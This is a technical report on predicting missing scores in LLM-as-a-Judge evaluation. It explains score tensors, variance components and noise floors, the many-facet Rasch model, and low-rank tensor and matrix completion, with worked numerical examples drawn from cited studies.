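# Predicting unevaluated scores in LLM-as-a-Judge evaluation

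## The table of judge scores and the argument for predicting part of it

In LLM-as-a-Judge evaluation, one large language model (LLM) grades what another has written. The practice caught on because answers to open questions are hard to score mechanically. Older automatic measures such as BLEU count the words an answer shares with a reference text and miss much of what makes an answer coherent or useful. Human graders notice these qualities, but they are slow and expensive. LLM judges are cheaper, but an evaluation that combines many questions, answering models and judges can require hundreds of thousands of judge calls. One way to reduce the cost is to make only some of the calls and predict the scores the rest would have returned.

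### Judges and their verdicts

To get a score, a program pastes a question and an answer into a prompt that describes a scale, sends the prompt to the model, and reads the number from the reply. *MultiwayPAM* (Watanabe and Sun, 2026) uses a scale from 1, for a terrible answer that is irrelevant or very partial, to 4, for an excellent answer that is relevant, direct and detailed. The model must write a rationale before it gives the number, and the prompt includes a promise of 100 high-end graphics processors for a correct rating.

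In pointwise scoring, the judge model gives a single answer a number. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring suits work where the absolute level matters, such as marking a student's solution against a rubric.

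Scores and pairwise preferences do not reliably convert into each other. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 and still not pick A when it sees them side by side. Pairwise preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the mismatch using two OpenAI models as judges on 29 tasks, with every judgment repeated 50 times. The average scores of the two competing answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant overall, yet the same judges kept picking a winner in pairwise comparisons.

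Pairwise verdicts can still fill a table of scores if every model faces the same opponent. The Arena-Hard benchmark, for example, compares every model's answers with those of one baseline model, which gives one score per model and question. When opponents vary, as on the public leaderboard Arena, each vote gives only a noisy measure of the difference between two entries. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, show that in that case adding the same constant to every model's score in a task category doesn't change the probability of any vote.

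In this report, a judge is an LLM with a fixed prompt, so changing the prompt makes a new judge. This follows *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which defines a rater as a backbone model together with an evaluation template. How large the change must be to make a new judge is partly a matter of taste. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and swapped synonyms as noise that a sound judge should withstand, but counts a reordered rubric or a new framing as a new measuring instrument. Even mild rewording lowered agreement in *JudgeSense* (2026), which gave 25 judges 880 items under two instructions with the same meaning but different wording. On all four tasks, the judges agreed with themselves less across the two wordings than under a single wording.

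One model can serve as many judges if it is given different personas, such as a nurse or a software engineer, or different rubrics, such as the separate 0-to-4 rubrics for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026). Combining variations multiplies the number of judgments. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) crossed five judge models with three rubrics and two answer orders, which made 30 judgments for every item.

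### The score tensor and the price of filling it

An answerer is the model, or the model plus its prompt, whose answers the judges score. The scores for Q questions, A answerers and J judges form a three-way table called the score tensor. Its modes are questions, answerers and judges, and each combination of one question, one answerer and one judge is a cell. The cell for question q, answerer a and judge j holds the score y(q, a, j) that the judge gives to that answerer's answer. With only one judge, the tensor reduces to a score matrix. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) uses such a matrix, with GPT-4 Turbo judging 154 models on 805 questions from the AlpacaEval benchmark.

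The observed cells are those for which somebody actually ran the judge. Their number divided by Q × A × J is the observed share. It can be very small: *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) started from a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks in which 4,493 of 59,408 cells held a number, a share of 7.6%. (A cell in that table is a model's result on a whole benchmark, not a judge's score for one answer, but the bookkeeping is the same.)

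Fifty questions and 50 answerers require 50 × 50 = 2,500 generated answers. If 50 judges score each answer, that makes 125,000 judge calls, which is the size of the tables that Watanabe and Sun built. Each additional judge or answerer adds 2,500 calls, and an additional answerer also requires 50 new answers.

Observing 10% of the scores cuts the judge calls to 12,500. If the cells are picked at random, however, nearly all the answers must still be generated. Each answer has 50 chances of being sampled, so only about 13 of the 2,500 answers would have no cell in the sample. With a single judge, each skipped cell saves generating the answer as well as scoring it. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) relies on that saving, which is largest when the answerer is an agent that makes long chains of tool calls.

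The judge mode is the one that grows unmanageably large. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) searches for good judge settings. It allows five output formats and four yes-or-no choices about the prompt, which gives 80 prompts. Each prompt can be combined in 56 ways with seven models, four temperatures (the setting for randomness in the output) and the option of averaging over both answer orders. Together, these ordinary choices produce 4,480 judges. The standard way to assess a judge is to have it rank 20 models on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard and compare the ranking with a human one. Doing this for all 4,480 would cost about $2 million by the paper's estimate, while its search cost about $2,000.

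Salinas and colleagues achieved that saving without predicting any scores. They checked judges against human verdicts on single pairs of answers, which separates good judges from bad with far fewer calls, and they dropped weak configurations early. The AlpacaEval approach needs about 72 million calls and their search needed 4.65 million, a factor of about 15. The rest of the thousandfold gap comes from the price per call, since they hosted open-weight models themselves and priced computing time at the rental rate for a graphics processor, 2.79 dollars an hour. The 2 million dollar figure is also uncertain. It assumes that scoring one model on AlpacaEval costs 24 dollars, whereas Zhou and colleagues estimated almost 800 dollars for 153 models, or about 5 dollars each. At that price the total would be nearer half a million dollars, still more than most people who want to tune a prompt could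 afford.

### Three targets

Predicting missing scores can serve any of three goals, and a method that works well for one can be useless for another.

The narrowest target is a single cell, the score one judge would have given one answer. Predicting it matters when individual scores have consequences, such as when they serve as preference labels for training or flag responses for safety review.

More often the target is an answerer's average over many cells, or its rank. Zhou and colleagues want to find only the answerer with the highest mean score, and consider it a waste of resources to establish which one is 84th out of 100. Fisch and colleagues estimate means and the differences between them. An average can be accurate even when many of its cells are wrong, because errors can cancel. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard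 questions three times, with nothing changed between runs. The overall scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, even though an average of 21.2% of the questions switched between win, loss and tie from one run to another. Of the 105 that switched between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the overall score changed little.

A predictor could also be inaccurate on individual cells and still get the average nearly right, provided its errors are not biased in one direction. Ranks can be even more stable than averages. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two judges scored 2,070 agent runs and differed in the level of their scores, but their average scores for each configuration ranked the configurations in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.999 on one metric). Ranks are less stable when competitors' scores are close. In Yorke's three identical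 runs, the same model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28, because several neighbours scored within about two points of it.

The remaining target is the rating a human would have given. Maia Polo and colleagues include humans in the same table as an additional rater, number 0, most of whose cells are empty. Filling in an LLM judge's cell does not fill in the human cell beside it. Without at least some human ratings, there is no way to tell from the LLM judges' scores how far they are from human opinion.

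### Two neighbouring economies

Completion here means predicting the unobserved cells from the observed ones. The calculation uses only the scores, not the text of the questions or answers.

Another approach trains a small model to read an answer and predict the judge's score from the text. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) have a model predict from the question alone, before it answers, whether a judge would call its answer great, ok or bad. A small model on a phone could then pass the hard questions to a larger one. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) leaves the scoring to the judge and uses small classifiers to estimate the probability that the judge's score for an item will fall within a set distance of a human expert's.

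Predictors that read text can estimate scores for a question that no judge has scored yet. Completion from scores alone can only use averages over other questions in that case, but it can detect patterns that are hard to see in the text, such as one persona giving lower scores to a certain group of questions. The two approaches can also be combined, and Fisch and colleagues note that their method could use extra information about each prompt and model.

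The other way to reduce the work of judging is to use fewer questions. A coreset is a small selection of questions that stands in for a whole benchmark, and the evaluator scores the answerers only on those. The early stopping in the judge search by Salinas and colleagues is similar, since the weaker judges were never run on most of the test material and nobody estimated how they would have judged it. Completion instead keeps the skipped questions and predicts a score for each empty cell.

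### The argument, and how to score a prediction

The case for completion rests on three premises.

1. Scores share structure. The cells of the tensor depend on far fewer quantities than there are cells.
2. A sample reveals that structure. The cells one can afford to observe are numerous enough, and well enough spread, to estimate those quantities.
3. The predicted score is the quantity wanted. What the evaluator needs is the judge's score, or something that follows from it.

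If all three hold, a sample of judge calls plus arithmetic can replace the full table. Suppose every score were just an overall mean plus a contribution from the question, one from the answerer and one from the judge. Then 148 numbers would determine all 125,000 cells of the 50 × 50 × 50 tensor.

Each premise can fail independently of the others. A table may have plenty of structure while the observed scores are an unrepresentative sample of it. In the benchmark table of *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, for example, popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented, whereas the standard guarantees for matrix completion assume that every cell was equally likely to be observed. The premise about the quantity wanted differs from the others because it concerns what the scores are for.

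The usual test of a completion method is to hide some scores that are already known, predict them from the others, and compare. The hidden scores are the held-out cells, and the usual summary of the comparison is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. With n held-out cells,

RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (predicted score − actual score)² ),

where the sum runs over those n cells. If a judge gave 4, 2 and 3 and the predictions were 3.5, 2.5 and 3, the errors are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the RMSE is about 0.41 points. Cells that were empty from the start cannot take part. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) observes this rule in its tests on benchmark results: it hides scores that exist and does not treat naturally missing entries as ground truth.

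RMSE squares each error, so large misses count heavily. An error of 2 points in one of four cells, with the other three exact, gives the same RMSE as an error of 1 point in all four. RMSE also has to be interpreted relative to the spread of the scores. Guessing the mean of the held-out scores every time gives an RMSE equal to their standard deviation, so an RMSE of 0.6 is a real improvement on guessing the mean if the standard deviation is 1.2, but no improvement if it is 0.6.

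RMSE on held-out cells helps test the premises about structure and sampling, but not the premise about the quantity wanted, because it compares predictions with the judge's own scores. Suppose a judge adds a point to every long answer, regardless of quality. A completion method that predicts every held-out score exactly, including the extra point, has an RMSE of zero, but every long answer in the completed table is still scored one point too high.

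## How much of a score the other scores can reveal

A judge's strictness affects thousands of cells, so it can be estimated from the judge's other scores. But if the same judge gives an answer a 4 today and a 3 tomorrow, the change could not have been predicted from any other score. Every table of judge scores contains both consistent patterns and random variation of this kind, and their proportion limits how accurately the missing scores can be predicted. Splitting each score into parts and measuring how much each part varies gives that limit.

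### The parts of a score

Let y(q, a, j, r) be the score that judge j gives on its r-th attempt to answerer a's answer to question q. It equals a sum:

y(q, a, j, r) = μ + Q(q) + A(a) + J(j) + QA(q, a) + QJ(q, j) + AJ(a, j) + QAJ(q, a, j) + e(q, a, j, r)

Here μ is the mean of all scores, and the other eight terms are departures from it.

| Term | Example | Scores that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
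| Question, Q | A tricky proof lowers everyone's score | Any scores on that question |
| Answerer, A | A strong model scores half a point above the mean | Any scores of that answerer |
| Judge, J | A strict judge gives 0.4 points less than the mean | Any scores by that judge |
| Question × answerer, QA | A weak model happens to know the chess rule the question turns on | Other judges' scores for the same answer |
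| Question × judge, QJ | A judge with a nurse persona marks every answer about dosage harshly | The judge's scores for other answers to the question |
| Answerer × judge, AJ | One judge scores a model's bulleted answers higher than other judges do | The judge's scores for the model's other answers |
| Three-way, QAJ | One judge marks a joke in one answer as a factual error | None directly |
| Repeat noise, e | The judge gives the answer 4 on one call and 3 on the next | None |

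Each interaction is what remains after subtracting the simpler terms. Suppose an answerer's scores average 0.5 points above the overall mean and a judge's scores average 0.4 points below it. The sum of these two effects gives a predicted average of 0.1 points above the mean for this judge's scores of this answerer. If the actual average is 0.4 points above the mean, AJ(a, j) is 0.3.

The terms average to zero and do not correlate with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the scores. Each of these variances is called a variance component and is written σ² with the term's letters. Educational researchers have long used variance components to study human raters, a method called generalizability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) adapts this method to LLM judges.

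An additive model predicts a cell from μ, Q, A and J alone. For a 50 × 50 × 50 table, that takes the 148 numbers mentioned earlier. A model of pairings adds the three two-way terms, which take about 7,200 more numbers. The three-way term has its own value in each of the 125,000 cells, so other cells help to predict it only if those values follow a pattern, such as one produced by a few hidden factors. Repeat noise is new on every call, so no method can predict it.

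### The lowest error a prediction can reach

Suppose a predictor knows some of the terms exactly and leaves out the rest. Its error in a cell is then the sum of the omitted terms. Because these do not correlate, the average squared error is the sum of their variances, and the RMSE is the square root of that sum:

- Additive model: √(σ²_QA + σ²_QJ + σ²_AJ + σ²_QAJ + σ²_e)
- Model of pairings: √(σ²_QAJ + σ²_e)
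- Any method at all: √σ²_e, the noise floor

Real predictors do worse, because they have to estimate their terms from a sample.

Kishore works with a complete set of variance components, though from simulated data. Three models score 120 written requests by learners of English on a scale from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same rubric and five runs of each combination. Requests, wordings and models take the place of questions, answerers and judges, but the arithmetic is the same. The eight components add up to 1.614, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.27 points. The two-way terms contribute 0.215, the three-way term 0.072 and repeat noise 0.108. An additive model could therefore reach an RMSE of 0.63 points at best. A model that also includes pairings could reach 0.42, and the noise floor is 0.33. On such a table, an RMSE of 0.2 over many held-out cells would suggest that the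 held-out scores had leaked into the fit.

Running the judge again predicts the old score less accurately than a predictor that reaches the noise floor. Both the old and new scores contain noise, so they typically differ by √2 × 0.33, or 0.46 points.

Estimating the noise floor requires repeated calls on identical input. If a judge scores the same answer 4 and then 3, half the squared difference is 0.5, and averaging this quantity over many cells estimates σ²_e. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) proves that in a design with four crossed factors, a single observation per cell leaves the highest-order interaction inseparable from noise, and the same argument applies to three factors.

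Setting the judge's temperature to zero does not remove the noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero with the model version fixed. From 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts flipped between runs, depending on the judge.

The amount of noise relative to other sources of variation differs widely between studies. In Yagubyan's 50-repeat experiment, 44.7% of the variance in pointwise scores came from the judge giving the same question different scores. On a German public-sector benchmark, *MÖVE* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 across ten runs of one judge, but 0.100 to 0.221 across three different judges.

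Noise matters much less for averages than for single cells. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed three judges' ratings of 141 answers to safety prompts. Repeat noise was a large component of the individual ratings but accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of their mean. The choice of judges accounted for 43.8%, because averaging over more answers doesn't cancel out a judge's strictness.

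### An additive prediction by hand

Take two questions, two answerers and two judges, which make eight cells, and suppose that somebody ran the judge on four of them.

| Question | Answerer | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The mean score is 3. Question 1 averages 3.5, so its effect is +0.5, and question 2's is −0.5. Answerer 1 averages 4, so its effect is +1, and answerer 2's is −1. Judge 1 averages 3.5, so its effect is +0.5, and judge 2's is −0.5. The prediction for question 1, answerer 1 and judge 2 is 3 + 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 4. The same calculation gives 3, 4 and 1 for the other three empty cells.

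The model also reproduces the four observed scores exactly, but this is not evidence for it, because four free parameters can always fit these four scores. Testing the model would require scores that were held out when fitting it.

Simple averages work here because each judge scored each answerer once and each question once. In an uneven sample, a judge who scored mostly strong answers would look lenient. The usual remedy is least squares, which estimates all the effects together by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores.

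### The additive model for graded scales

Sums of effects can stray off the scale, predicting 5.6 where the maximum is 5. They also treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The many-facet Rasch model avoids both problems by adding up the effects on a different scale and turning the result into a probability for each grade. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, presented it for human examiners. For LLM judges it reads:

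log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ_a − δ_q − α_j − τ_k

P(k) is the probability that judge j gives grade k to answerer a on question q. The answerer's ability is θ_a, the question's difficulty is δ_q and the judge's severity is α_j. The threshold τ_k describes how hard it is to get from grade k − 1 to grade k, and the thresholds need not be evenly spaced. All four are in logits, or log-odds units. The predicted score is the average of the grades weighted by their probabilities.

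One extra logit of severity multiplies the odds that a judge gives the higher of two neighbouring grades, rather than the lower, by about 0.37. The effect in points depends on how good the answer is. On a three-grade scale with thresholds at −1 and 1, the expected score of a middling answer drops from 2.00 to 1.60. An answer three logits better is already close to the top grade, so its expected score drops only from 2.88 to 2.71.

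Severity means only a tendency to choose lower grades. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine LLMs rate social media comments, and higher grades mean more hateful, so a severe rater is less likely to label a comment hateful. Severity also does not measure accuracy. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average.

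These differences distort rankings when different judges score different answerers. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend the Rasch model because otherwise a language model with a lenient judge can outrank a better one with a strict judge. Linacre and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in a certification exam for laboratory technicians. Fifteen examiners marked 287 candidates on 15 tasks, but only one examiner marked each piece of work, so one in fifteen of the possible scores was observed. After adjusting for the examiners' severity, the Rasch model rated one candidate with 25 points marginally more able than another with 33.

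The model can be fitted to such a sparse table because it uses only the scores that exist, as Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* points out. But those scores must link the judges, questions and answerers to one another. If one judge scores every answer to question 1 and another scores every answer to question 2, there is no way to tell whether lower scores on one question come from a harder question or a stricter judge.

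The model can leave out a substantial part of a score. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted it to 17 LLM judges' ratings of 1,600 news summaries on four qualities, using a 1-to-5 scale. The fitted ratings had an RMSE of 0.831 against the actual ones, even though the model was fitted to those same ratings and had a separate quality parameter for each summary. The judges ran with random sampling switched off, so most of the error probably came from interactions rather than repeat noise. The estimates of summary quality were still stable, with a reliability of 0.948, because each used 68 ratings.

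Researchers in the Rasch tradition usually treat such misfit as a warning about the raters or the rubric, and don't add terms just to make the data fit. But when the aim is to predict a missing score, the prediction should account for a judge reliably underrating one answerer.

### Anand's crossed study

Separating all these terms requires a grid in which every judge scores every answer several times. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses about 350,000 judgments collected for this purpose. Its main results are based on four complete grids, which contain about 151,000 of those judgments. Forty-two systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each, answered the public question sets. Nine judges each scored every answer three times, from 0 to 5, under one general rubric.

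The questions came from three public benchmarks: 42 from MT-Bench, 32 from AlpacaEval 2 and 17 from Arena-Hard. Anand added a screened set of 30 questions, picked because answerers' scores had differed strongly on them in a pilot. Only 36 of the answerers and 23 duplicates of them answered this set.

At first the judges seemed to have no repeat noise, because the gateway relaying the calls was caching replies and returned the stored text in 99.8% of the repeat cells. Without the response identifiers in the logs, which revealed the caching, the study would have measured a noise floor of zero. Any evaluation that uses a caching gateway can make the same mistake.

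Anand publishes the answerer shares and some of the other components. The other entries below follow by algebra from the published reliabilities and ceilings, which the next subsection explains. Each entry is a percentage of a single score's variance, with all nine judges included.

| Term | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Screened set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer | 4.5 | 4.1 | 19.2 | 16.6 |
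| Answerer × judge | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Question × answerer, three-way and repeat noise together | 67 | 53 | 54 | 49 |
| Question, judge and question × judge together | 26 | 41 | 21 | 29 |

The published figures are enough to split the third row further for two of the sets. On MT-Bench, question × answerer accounts for 29%, the three-way term for 27% and repeat noise for about 10%. On the screened set, the shares are 17%, 25% and 7%.

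Knowing which system wrote an answer therefore helps very little in predicting its score on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard separates the systems better, although that result comes from only 17 questions. The shares also depend on which systems are compared. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the answerer share fell to 2.8% on MT-Bench and 1.9% on the screened set, but only to 15.7% on Arena-Hard.

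On MT-Bench, the variance components add up to about 0.98, so the standard deviation of a score is 0.99 points. Even if the question × judge term were zero, an additive model could not have an RMSE below about 0.83. A perfect model of pairings would have an RMSE of 0.61, and the noise floor is about 0.32. So most of the gain over guessing the mean must come from interactions.

### The ceiling with a single judge

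Anand's main concern is how well average scores separate the answerers. When all of them face the same questions and judges, a hard question or a strict judge affects everyone equally and drops out of the comparison. With n_Q questions, n_J judges and n_R repeats, the error variance of an answerer's average is:

σ²_δ = σ²_AJ / n_J + σ²_QA / n_Q + σ²_QAJ / (n_Q × n_J) + σ²_e / (n_Q × n_J × n_R)

The reliability of the comparison is σ²_A / (σ²_A + σ²_δ), the share of the variance in those averages that reflects lasting differences between answerers. With one judge and ever more questions, every error term shrinks towards zero except σ²_AJ. Reliability therefore cannot rise above

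ceiling = σ²_A / (σ²_A + σ²_AJ).

On MT-Bench, the answerer component is 0.044 and the answerer × judge component is about 0.029, which limits the reliability of a single judge from this panel to 0.60, however many questions are used. Evaluators often ask for a reliability of 0.8.

How much the other scores reveal about a score depends greatly on the panel of judges. Six of the nine judges were current models, three each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The others were a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a copy of one of the six accessed through a different provider. Anand regards the six as the panel someone would assemble today.

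| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, by nine-judge figures | Judges needed for 0.8, by six-judge figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers of judges assume 30 questions and three repeats. With current judges, only MT-Bench still has a ceiling below 0.8, and it is only slightly below, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87.

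The scoring instructions matter about as much as the panel. Anand rescored MT-Bench with the benchmark's own template, its 1-to-10 scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched material with eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. In a smaller test, four judges compared each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer, and the ceiling reached 0.986, although the order of the two answers affected the verdict. The ceiling is therefore lowest when judges give absolute scores using only a general rubric, and low ceilings are not inherent in LLM judging.

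### What completion can learn

The ceiling depends on whether a different judge would agree, so it treats a judge's leanings towards particular answerers as error. Completion usually has the narrower task of predicting what the judges in the table would have said, and those leanings are part of the score to be predicted. Kishore draws this distinction between a panel that stands for judges in general and a panel that is itself the measuring instrument. In the simulated example, a design with four prompts and three models has a reliability of 0.93 when the panel stands for judges in general and 0.98 when it is the instrument.

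Completion cannot raise the ceiling when there is only one judge, because even perfect predictions for a thousand unscored questions would be no more informative than running that judge on all of them. Exceeding the ceiling requires information from other judges, though each could score only a sample of the questions.

Whether a two-way term is worth learning depends on its size and on how many observed scores can be used to estimate it. Suppose a judge has scored n of an answerer's answers and the other effects are known. The average residual then estimates AJ(a, j) with an error variance of (σ²_QAJ + σ²_e) / n, which is roughly 0.37 / n using the MT-Bench components. The term itself has a variance of only 0.029, so with fewer than about 13 scored answers per answerer-judge pair, adding the raw estimate to a prediction gives a larger expected squared error than leaving the term out.

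A model can avoid the harm by shrinking the estimate towards zero when there are few scores, but then the scores improve its predictions only slightly. If 10% of the scores on 42 questions are observed, each pair of answerer and judge has about four. Even with the best amount of shrinkage, four scores reduce the typical error from this term only from 0.17 to 0.15 points. An error of this size is negligible in a single cell but more serious in an average, because it is the same in every predicted cell for that answerer and judge and so does not cancel.

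The question × answerer term is much easier to learn because it is ten times as large on MT-Bench and every judge who scores an answer supplies evidence about it. By the same calculation, scores from four other judges reduce the typical error this term causes from 0.53 to 0.26 points. A table with a single judge lacks that evidence, so the question × answerer term becomes as hard to predict as the three-way term is in a full tensor.

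The remaining three-way term accounts for 27% of the variance on MT-Bench and 25% on the screened set. This is consistent with Messing's finding of negligible three-way interactions in the safety data, because those interactions involve temperature. In that data, each answer together with its prompt counts as one item, so the interaction between item and judge already contains Anand's three-way term.

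A judge's unusual score for one answer might still be predictable if it fits a wider pattern. For instance, a judge that penalises missing citations will give certain answerers lower scores on certain questions, and its other scores could reveal this pattern. Without such a pattern, the only way to learn the three-way term in a cell is to run the judge on that cell.

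## Low-rank structure: a few hidden factors behind many scores

A table of judges' scores has low rank when a few hidden factors reproduce all of it. Missing citations could be one such factor. Each answer has a number for how badly it lacks citations, and each judge has a number for how heavily it penalises the lack. Multiplying the two gives the points that the judge takes off that answer for missing citations. For 2,500 answers and 50 judges, 2,550 numbers describe this factor across 125,000 cells. A completion method can estimate both sets of numbers from the scores, so nobody has to count citations or even suspect that they matter.

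### Rank

Consider a matrix whose rows are answers and whose columns are judges. Its rank is the smallest number r for which every score is a sum of r products, each of one number for the answer and one for the judge:

y(i, j) = u₁(i) v₁(j) + u₂(i) v₂(j) + … + u_r(i) v_r(j)

In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row. An n × n matrix of rank r has (2n − r) × r free parameters, as Candès and Recht point out in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008). A 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 therefore has 2,500 cells but only 196 free parameters.

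An additive table already has low rank. If every score is an overall mean plus an answer effect R and a judge effect J, then

μ + R(i) + J(j) = [μ + R(i)] × 1 + 1 × J(j),

which is a sum of two products.

The additive model does not allow for a judge that stretches or compresses the scale. Suppose three answers average 2, 3 and 4 across the panel, and one judge gives them 2.5, 3 and 3.5. This judge is neither strict nor lenient overall, so an additive model predicts 2, 3 and 4. The judge's scores differ from these predictions by +0.5, 0 and −0.5, which are the answers' distances from the mean (−1, 0 and 1) multiplied by −0.5. Adding one such product, with a separate multiplier for each judge, corrects the predictions for every judge that stretches or compresses the scale, so this behaviour adds one factor to the additive model. The rank of the whole matrix stays at 2 because each score is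 s(j) × t(i) + b(j) × 1, a sum of two products, where t is the answer's quality, s the judge's stretch and b its offset.

### Two forms for a three-way table

The CP form (short for canonical polyadic) extends the idea to three modes by multiplying one number from each and adding up R such products:

y(q, a, j) = Σ_k u_k(q) × v_k(a) × w_k(j), with k running from 1 to R

For the citation habit, u is how much a question calls for sources, v is how often an answerer leaves them out, and w is how many points the judge takes off for that. The score drops a lot only if all three are large. The table's CP rank is the smallest number of factors, R, that reproduces it.

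The Tucker form gives each mode its own number of factors and lets them combine freely:

y(q, a, j) = Σ_k Σ_l Σ_m g(k, l, m) × u_k(q) × v_l(a) × w_m(j)

The numbers g form a small table called the core. If question factor 1 is the need for sources, answerer factor 2 is terseness and judge factor 1 is a preference for detail, then g(1, 2, 1) sets how many points that combination gains or loses. The CP form is the special case in which the core is zero except where k, l and m are equal. The block models in the next section are another special case, in which each question, answerer or judge has a 1 for its own cluster and 0 for the others. Li and colleagues use the Tucker form to model the hidden abilities behind human votes on Arena, with modes such as model, task category and language.

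These forms need very few parameters for a 50 × 50 × 50 table:

| Form | Free parameters | Share of the 125,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 148 | 0.1% |
| CP, one product | 148 | 0.1% |
| CP, five products | 740 | 0.6% |
| Tucker, 3 × 3 × 3 core | 450 | 0.4% |
| Tucker, 5 × 5 × 5 core | 800 | 0.6% |
| All two-way terms | 7,351 | 5.9% |
| Matrix of 2,500 answers × 50 judges, rank 5 | 12,725 | 10.2% |

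Each CP product has 148 free parameters rather than 150, because doubling one mode's numbers and halving another's leaves the product unchanged. A Tucker form with r factors per mode has r³ + 3r(50 − r) free parameters. The last row of the table gives the count for a matrix with a separate row for each answer, without recording which question and answerer the answer came from. At rank 5, such a matrix has more free parameters than a 10% sample has scores.

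An additive three-way table is a sum of three products: [μ + Q(q)] × 1 × 1, 1 × A(a) × 1, and 1 × 1 × J(j). Its Tucker core is only 2 × 2 × 2.

### Completing a table

Here three judges have scored some of three answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Judge 2 | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Judge 3 | ? | 3 | ? |

If the table has rank 1, each judge's scores are a fixed multiple of judge 1's. Judge 2 gave half of judge 1's score on the two answers both scored, so its missing score is half of 2, or 1. Judge 3 gave 3 where judge 1 gave 4, so its missing scores are three quarters of 8 and of 2, or 6 and 1.5. An additive model does worse here. Judge 2's scores are 4 and 2 points below judge 1's, an average of 3, so the additive model predicts 2 − 3 = −1 for answer 3, which is off the scale.

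A 3 × 3 matrix of rank 1 has five free parameters, so one of the six observed scores is left over as a check. The scores pass this check because 8/4 = 4/2. Judge 3's predictions can't be checked this way because Judge 3 has only one observed score. If that score had been 4, the predictions would have been 8 and 2.

Real scores are noisy and rarely form exact ratios, so programs look for a low-rank table that fits the observed scores closely. Many use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a complete matrix into products and orders them by size. The size of each product is its singular value. Keeping the first r products gives the closest matrix of rank r in squared error. The SVD needs a complete matrix, though, and iterative SVD gets round this by starting from guesses. Fisch and colleagues run it as follows:

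1. Fill each empty cell with the mean of its row.
2. Compute the SVD and keep only the largest product.
3. Copy the resulting values into the empty cells, leaving the observed scores unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the largest 2, 4 and 8 products, and then four times with 16.

The scores of judges 1 and 2 for answers 2 and 3 show how the guesses improve. Judge 1 gave the two answers 4 and 2, while judge 2 gave answer 2 a 2 and has no score for answer 3. The row mean puts a 2 in the empty cell. If every round keeps a single product, this value falls to 1.45, then 1.18, then 1.07, approaching the 1 found by hand.

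Scores that are only right or wrong need a different fit, because sums of products can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, put the products on the log-odds scale instead:

P(answerer i is right on question j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = u₁(i) v₁(j) + … + u_r(i) v_r(j)

A program fits this logistic factorization by adjusting the factors to lower the average loss over the observed cells plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the factors' squares. The loss for each cell is −log P if the answer was right and −log(1 − P) if it was wrong. If z is 1.5, for example, P is 0.82, so the loss is 0.20 for a right answer and 1.70 for a wrong one. Without the penalty, the factors of an answerer that got every sampled question right could grow without limit, and the predictions would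 become far too confident. Tolochinsky and colleagues estimate the question factors from earlier models' results and freeze them, so each new result requires refitting only the answerers' factors.

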